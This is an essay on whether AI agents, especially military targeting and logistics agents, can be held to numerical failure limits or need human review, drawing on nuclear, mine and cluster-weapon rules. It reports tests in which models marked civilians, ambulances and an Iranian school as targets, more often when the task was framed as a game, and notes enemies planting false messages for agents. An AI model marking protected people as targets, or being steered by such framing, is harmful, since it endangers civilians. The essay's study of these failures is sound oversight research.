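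The experiment has other limits as a model for office work. The researchers supplied the strategy, and if it had been wrong, even unanimous votes would not have solved the puzzle. The system also counted votes by looking for identical answers. This is easy when the answer is "move disk 2 to the middle peg", but two good replies to a customer may not share a sentence. Meyerson and colleagues leave tasks that need planning mostly to future work, though they report promising early results on multiplication. For the puzzle itself, a short conventional program could check each move against the strategy and catch shared errors as well as random ones.

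### A person as the guard

Many companies would rather have a person approve the agent's actions. Safety engineers treat this person much like any other protective component. Chambers's slides roughly equate the human error probability, the chance that someone gets a task wrong, with a machine's probability of failure on demand.

The best-known figures come from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. They estimated that someone who checks another person's routine work misses an error about 10% of the time with written instructions and about 20% of the time without them. If the check requires active work, such as taking a separate measurement, the figure falls to about 1%. These are largely expert judgements about nuclear plants, so they may be quite wrong for an office. But a reviewer who misses 10% of dangerous proposals would fail 200 times as often as the guard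 in the SIL 3 example, and even a 1% miss rate would be 20 times too high.

People also check less carefully when a machine is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. Pan and colleagues list it among the human causes of AI failures. In a 1999 laboratory study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated aircraft. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. They missed events the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when other instruments showed it was wrong.

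High volume makes both problems worse. At 100,000 tasks a year, a single reviewer has to check 400 proposals every working day, with 72 seconds for each. About ten proposals a year are dangerous, or one every five weeks. A reviewer who misses 10% of them lets through one accident a year, and one who has stopped reading carefully and misses half lets through five.

Improving an agent can make its reviewer less careful. Suppose an agent makes ten dangerous proposals a year and the reviewer misses 10% of them, so there is one accident a year. If the agent improves to one dangerous proposal a year, but the reviewer relaxes and misses 50%, the tenfold improvement in the agent only halves the accident rate, to one every two years.

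The company can help by sending the reviewer fewer, riskier cases. If a simple rule picks out 1% of the proposals, and that 1% includes all the dangerous ones, the reviewer sees four a day, of which one in 100 is dangerous. The reviewer then has time to open the invoice and call the supplier, which is closer to the active kind of checking.

A company cannot easily tell whether a reviewer remains careful, and Chambers raises the same doubt about plant operators whose reliability was estimated years earlier. The company can test the reviewer by planting fake dangerous proposals among the real ones, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. But showing that the reviewer misses fewer than one in 2,000 would take 6,000 planted proposals, six times the number of real cases the reviewer sees in a year.

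A person and an automatic rule may do better together than either does alone. If the rule misses one dangerous proposal in 200 and the person misses one in ten, the pair would miss one in 2,000, provided their failures are independent. They probably aren't, because proposals that get past the rule are likely to look normal to a person too.

### Which harms can a guard check?

A guard needs a rule that it can check before the action takes effect. Zheng and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible, because a rule may depend on something hidden, on future events or on information that isn't available in time. Payments, deletions and intelligence assessments differ greatly in how far their rules can be checked beforehand.

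| Agent's action | What a guard can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | The amount, the payee and the total paid that day | Whether the supplier really did the work |
| Deleting a file | Its location and age, and whether there is a backup | Whether somebody still needs it |
| Writing an intelligence assessment | Whether the cited reports exist and contain the quoted words | Whether the conclusion is true |

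A cap on payments is close to the ideal case. The guard only has to compare two numbers, and if all copies of the agent share one daily limit, that limit also caps the loss from a mistake they all make at once. Some wrong payments will still fit under the limit, but the company can set it low enough to afford them.

Deletion is harder because a colleague may be the only one who knows a file is still needed. A guard can protect certain folders completely, but a rule for everything else would either block useful work or let some mistakes through. A better solution is for the guard to move a file to a holding area for 30 days when the agent asks to delete it. The company then doesn't need to know in advance who wants the file, as long as that person notices it's missing within those 30 days.

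Neither solution works well for an intelligence assessment. Suppose an agent reads intercepted messages and satellite reports and concludes that a warehouse contains weapons. A guard can confirm that the sources exist, but the conclusion can be wrong even if every quotation is accurate. The assessment has no amount to cap, and keeping it for 30 days doesn't make it more accurate. A second analyst could work from the same reports without seeing the agent's answer, but the same false source might mislead both.

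The allocation method also fails here because it starts with the number of dangerous proposals a year, and nobody can count the false assessments if the truth about most warehouses is discovered years later or never.

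## What would a numerical target mean for military agents?

Some weapons rules already limit how often a weapon may fail dangerously. All the limits in the table apply to physical devices.

| Event | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions | 1 in a billion | Weapon lifetime |
| Accidental nuclear detonation in a crash, fire or similar event | 1 in a million | Accident |
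| Nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT when the weapon's ordinary explosive goes off at one point | 1 in a million | Such explosion |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine fails to destroy itself within 30 days | 1 in 10 | Activated mine |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine still works after 120 days | 1 in 1,000 | Activated mine |
| Bomblet from a US cluster weapon fails to explode (2008 policy, reversed in 2017) | 1 in 100 | Bomblet |

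### Nuclear weapons

The three nuclear limits appear in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook. The first two come from a 1968 letter by Carl Walske, who chaired a committee that set requirements for new nuclear weapons. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) traces the letter to two bomber crashes, at Palomares in Spain and near Thule in Greenland, which scattered radioactive material over a wide area.

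The accident record can't show that weapons meet these limits. Wolfgang counts 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. By the usual formula, that supports only the claim that the chance of a detonation per accident is below about one in 11, at 95% confidence. Even this overstates the evidence, because some of the weapons didn't have their nuclear material inserted.

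Testing a single part to one in a million is almost impossible too, since it would take far more copies than anyone would ever build. Engineers therefore put two independent safety devices in series and require each to fail no more than once in 1,000 times:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

About 3,000 clean tests of each device would support this, as long as nothing defeats both devices at once.

These devices, called stronglinks, work like electrical combination locks. Each one opens only for its own pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning or a power surge is extremely unlikely to produce. One pattern signals that a person intends to use the weapon, and the other signals that the weapon is following its expected flight path. The weapon also contains a weaklink, a part it needs to detonate but that breaks early in a fire or crash. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before damaging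 the locks.

Numerical limits suit this design because engineers know what kinds of energy could set the weapon off and can block nearly all of them. A language-model agent is useful because it responds to almost any text, so engineers cannot restrict its input as narrowly.

Even here, the list of possible accidents may be incomplete. In 1964 a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons caught fire after an accident on an icy runway, exposing the weapons to a combination of cold and heat that their designers had not anticipated. In *A Perfect Record*, Rowan also warns that these risk assessments rely on little data and subjective judgements, and may not adequately account for human error.

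The nuclear rules combine numerical limits with a required human action. The weapon can't store the pattern that signals intent, so a person has to enter it. The numerical limits cover only accidental detonations, not how often a president may be wrong to order an attack.

### Mines and cluster weapons

*Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 addition to a UN treaty on conventional weapons, covers mines that armies scatter by artillery, rocket or aircraft. Its technical annex requires anti-personnel mines of this kind to have a mechanism that destroys them and a backup that makes them inoperable, such as a battery that runs out. If the mechanism fails in 10% of mines, the backup may leave only 1% of those working:

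0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Testers can check the two parts separately. By the same formula, they need 29 failure-free tests of the self-destruct mechanism and 299 of the backup, instead of 2,995 of the whole mine. This assumes that whatever stops the mechanism doesn't also keep the battery going, which is fairly plausible because a battery runs down whether or not anything else in the mine works.

Cluster weapons release many small bomblets, and those that don't explode can kill people years later. Testers measure the failure rate by firing the weapons on a range and counting the duds. People can agree on what counts as a dud, but the rate depends on where the bomblets land, so even a bomblet's failure rate needs an operational profile, a description of the conditions of use. Israel's M85 bomblet had a reputation for failing less than 1% of the time, but after the 2006 war in Lebanon, investigators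 estimated its failure rate there at about 10%.

In 2008 the Pentagon decided that, after 2018, US forces could use only cluster weapons that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* calls this requirement "unwaiverable". But the Pentagon postponed it indefinitely in a November 2017 memo, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) says that under the new policy, commanders may in extreme situations use weapons that don't meet the 1% limit. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells that it said had a failure rate of no more than 2.35%.

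The Pentagon could still measure duds in 2017, but it dropped the deadline because it didn't want to give up the weapons before it had replacements. Any limit on a military agent could face the same pressure in a war.

### Rules for autonomous weapons and military software

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, aims to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, but it sets no numerical reliability target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy that adapts, and senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use.

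The Pentagon last revised the directive in 2023, and people disagree about what its central term covers. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the definitions need only an update. The Pentagon is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and in December *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a memo with deadlines for setting it up.

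The directive probably doesn't cover an agent that only suggests targets to a person, because such an agent doesn't attack anything, even though its suggestion may be the most important step in the attack.

MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, has numerical probability levels for hazards in general but handles software separately. Its 2012 edition states that the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't come from historical data. Engineers instead classify software by how much control it has and how severe an accident could be. The standard requires more analysis and testing as either increases.

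If software can cause a catastrophic accident and nobody has time to intervene, the standard requires engineers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and then test it in depth. If the software only provides information for a person's decision, they may be able to skip analysing its design and code. This makes sense if the person checks the information properly, but if they approve whatever appears on the screen, the software has far more control than its category suggests.

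Britain's equivalent for AI is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It requires military organisations to make senior officers responsible for their use of AI and to show that each system is dependable enough for its purpose. It sets no general failure rate. A project could set its own, but would have to define every clause of the target itself.

### Language models in the Iran campaign

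Language models already help choose targets. In the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the military used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and supports targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that it generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

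A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 1% were wrong, there would be ten wrong targets a day. Nobody has published the actual error rate.

Most US military AI is still narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). Drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots. But models are becoming more capable. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), some models did military and intelligence tasks that previously required scarce human experts, such as locating people from fragments of information.

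The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but argue that the Pentagon hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate the models. In a June memo, the president asked for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but didn't make any office responsible for the work or fund it.

Thirty days would be enough to run tens of thousands of simulated cases, but probably not to build a realistic test, have experts judge the results and investigate the failures, especially if the model's successor arrives a few months later.

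### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Just before the campaign, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about limits on Claude's use. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Сизов (2026) summarises the two positions in *ШІ моделі можна обманом змусити ідентифікувати цивільних осіб як військові цілі*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI was too unreliable to make life-or-death decisions without a person. The Pentagon said it should be able to use the technology for any lawful military purpose.

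In a statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not reject them on principle. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", and its officials objected to a company setting terms for military operations. In March it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By May it had cleared eight frontier AI suppliers for its most secret networks, up from one.

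The two sides were partly arguing about different things, Amodei about whether the models work well enough and the Pentagon about who gets to decide. The Pentagon could have accepted Amodei's technical judgement and still refused to let a supplier write it into a contract.

Neither position included a failure rate. "Not reliable enough" implies that some level would be enough, but Amodei didn't give one. "Lawful" doesn't provide a number either, because the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians but doesn't set an acceptable percentage of mistakes.

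The available measurements support Amodei's judgement about current models. Even the best ones get some easy questions wrong, and most of the mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* involved visual perception, which is essential for recognising targets in images. But the exam tests models on things like coffee mugs, so its results don't show how often a model would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

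### What Vals AI tested

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran a test closer to this problem. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) examined whether models would take part in targeting, in three settings:

- Models marked targets in drone pictures of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The battlefield contained soldiers and armoured vehicles, but also civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics.
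- Models surveyed a battlefield and reported whether they could see people. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then saw pictures of the casualties. In one version they also chose where the drone went next.
- Models marked and ranked targets in real satellite pictures of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex.

Most of the drone pictures were computer-generated. The satellite pictures were from 2024 and 2025, before a US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

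The test covered 14 models from eight developers. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half identified targets when first asked, and almost all did so if the researchers told them it was a game. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Most continued the survey after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and saw pictures of the aftermath following 20 of its reports.

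EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) gives the rates at which four of the models marked the school as a target, each based on 32 runs.

| Model | Ordinary request | Presented as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

The increase for Opus 5.5 is a difference of one run. A count of zero does not establish a rate near zero, because a model with a true rate of almost 9% would have a 5% chance of never marking the school in 32 runs. All the runs involved the same place, so they provide little evidence about other schools.

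A model can avoid marking the school by recognising it or by refusing the whole task, so the share of runs in which it marks the school depends on both accuracy and willingness. Willingness has changed a lot between versions. According to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 marked at least one target of any kind in 6% of runs on the satellite pictures, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The older model's low figure does not show that it was better at telling schools from barracks.

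Vals AI's results are useful for setting a reliability target mainly because they show how much a model's behaviour can depend on wording. If a model's rate goes from 0% to 41% when someone calls the task a game, a target has to specify the prompt as well as the pictures. The results can't supply a failure rate for Maven, because Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real military systems, and did not ask the models to decide whether to strike. In Maven, the model also has other data, and people review its suggestions.

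### The case for an outcome standard

An outcome standard would let the military decide how to meet the limit. Its supporters can point to the weaknesses of human oversight. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe reports that an algorithm identified the Minab school from out-of-date data and that people failed to catch the mistake. If those reports are right, requiring a person to approve each target would not have saved the school.

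A rule that requires human involvement is also easy to satisfy without making anyone safer, since an officer who approves 1,000 targets a day without reading them still meets it. An outcome standard would count wrongly chosen targets no matter who approved them, which would give the military a reason to find out whether the officer's review prevents errors.

Outcome standards also allow the use of machines that do better than people. If an agent made half as many wrong nominations as experienced analysts working on the same cases, more people would die if the military insisted on using the analysts. In some jobs people are too slow. For decades, ships have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defences of this kind from its senior review. These guns have the narrow task of shooting at fast objects heading for the ship.

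Testing claims that AI makes war more precise requires a measured outcome, such as a count of civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. Early Maven analysed drone video and was not a language model.

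### The case for required human involvement

The best argument for requiring a person is that nobody can yet show that a targeting agent meets a strict limit. People would first have to agree on what counts as a failure. A strike on a school clearly does, but many cases are harder to judge. The law of war allows some attacks that will harm civilians, as long as the expected harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage, and honest lawyers who know all the facts can disagree about whether it is.

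The military would then have to find the failures, and any it missed would make the measured failure rate too low. The undercount is likely to be largest where the fighting is worst, because investigators can't get there. The force that carried out the strikes also has little reason to look hard.

There are also too few real cases to verify a strict limit. A limit of one wrong nomination in 10,000 would again require about 30,000 cases without an error. Even if investigators had confirmed that all 13,000 strikes on Iran were correct, they could claim only a rate below about one in 4,300, and that figure would apply only to one enemy in one country over 38 days. Between wars there are no real cases, so the military has to rely on exercises and simulations.

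The enemy also changes the conditions on purpose, whereas lightning doesn't adapt to a stronglink. An army that discovers how an agent recognises missile launchers can build decoys or hide the launchers in delivery lorries. The agent's old tests then no longer match the conditions it faces. An enemy can also plant false messages for the agent to read.

Having a person approve targets doesn't remove any of these problems. Decoys fool people too, and nobody has measured the error rate of the officers who approve targets. But a person can judge a situation that the tests left out, and can be held responsible. Steckler recommends clear minimum requirements for AI systems as well as "meaningful human authority and accountability over the use of force".

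Removing the person has already led to deaths. Cole and Wilkinson report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in that war of a weapon killing civilians without any human involvement. One case is not enough to compare such drones with those that people fly.

### An agent that routes supplies

An army might use an agent to plan deliveries of food, fuel and spare parts. The agent would receive requests from units, check the stock, and assign lorries and routes. An outcome standard suits this agent fairly well. The army could define a serious failure as a delivery that goes to the wrong unit, contains the wrong items, or arrives more than 12 hours late because of the agent's plan. The receiving unit will notice the failure, usually within a day, and has good reason to report it.

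At 2,000 requests a week, the army would also need only about ten days to collect enough deliveries without a serious failure to support a limit of one in 1,000. It could assign a random half of the requests to human planners and compare their results with the agent's. If the agent did better, there would be little reason to have a person approve every delivery of tinned food.

An agent that always picks the fastest road will score well on punctuality but make convoys easy to ambush. The army would therefore also have to count attacks on convoys and decide which of them a different route would have avoided. Peacetime results also may not carry over to a war, when bridges are destroyed and the enemy jams communications or sends false reports about roads.

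Errors also vary in severity, since a late delivery of blood can kill someone while a late delivery of paint is only a nuisance. The army could let the agent handle routine supplies under a numerical limit and require a planner to approve medical supplies, ammunition and any route near the front. If those made up 2% of requests, the planner would have 40 a week to check, which leaves enough time to call the unit and ask about the road.

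### An agent that nominates targets

For an agent that reads intercepted messages and satellite pictures and suggests buildings to bomb, a limit on wrong suggestions has every problem raised in the case for human involvement. Mistakes are especially hard to find because the people who know whether a suggestion was wrong are often dead or on the enemy's side.

A limit on the failure rate also doesn't account for how severe each failure is. If every strike on Iran had followed a nomination from an agent that was wrong once in 10,000 times, the campaign would have included only 1.3 wrong targets on average. But one of those targets could have been the school at Minab, so an agent could meet the limit and still cause one of the worst mistakes of the war.

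The army could still set numerical limits for parts of the job. For example, it could require the agent to recognise known schools and hospitals in at least 9,999 of 10,000 varied test pictures. It could also plant outdated records in a test, such as a file that lists a school as a barracks, and count how often the agent notices the conflict with newer pictures. Ordinary software can block the nomination of any site on a list of protected sites. But if the list is as old as the agent's data, both will miss any school opened since.

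These tests would be useful conditions for putting an agent into service. They don't cover judgments such as whether the men in a picture are fighters or farmers, or whether destroying a radio mast is worth the likely deaths nearby. The case for requiring a person to make those decisions is much stronger, at least until someone can count the mistakes.

The requirement would have to give the person enough time and independent information to find a mistake. Suppose a proper review takes 30 minutes and uses sources that the agent didn't choose. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would then take 500 hours of work, or 21 trained people on duty at all times. At one reported peak of 5,000 targets a day, it would take 104. A military that can't provide those people would have to strike fewer targets or strike some that nobody has properly reviewed.
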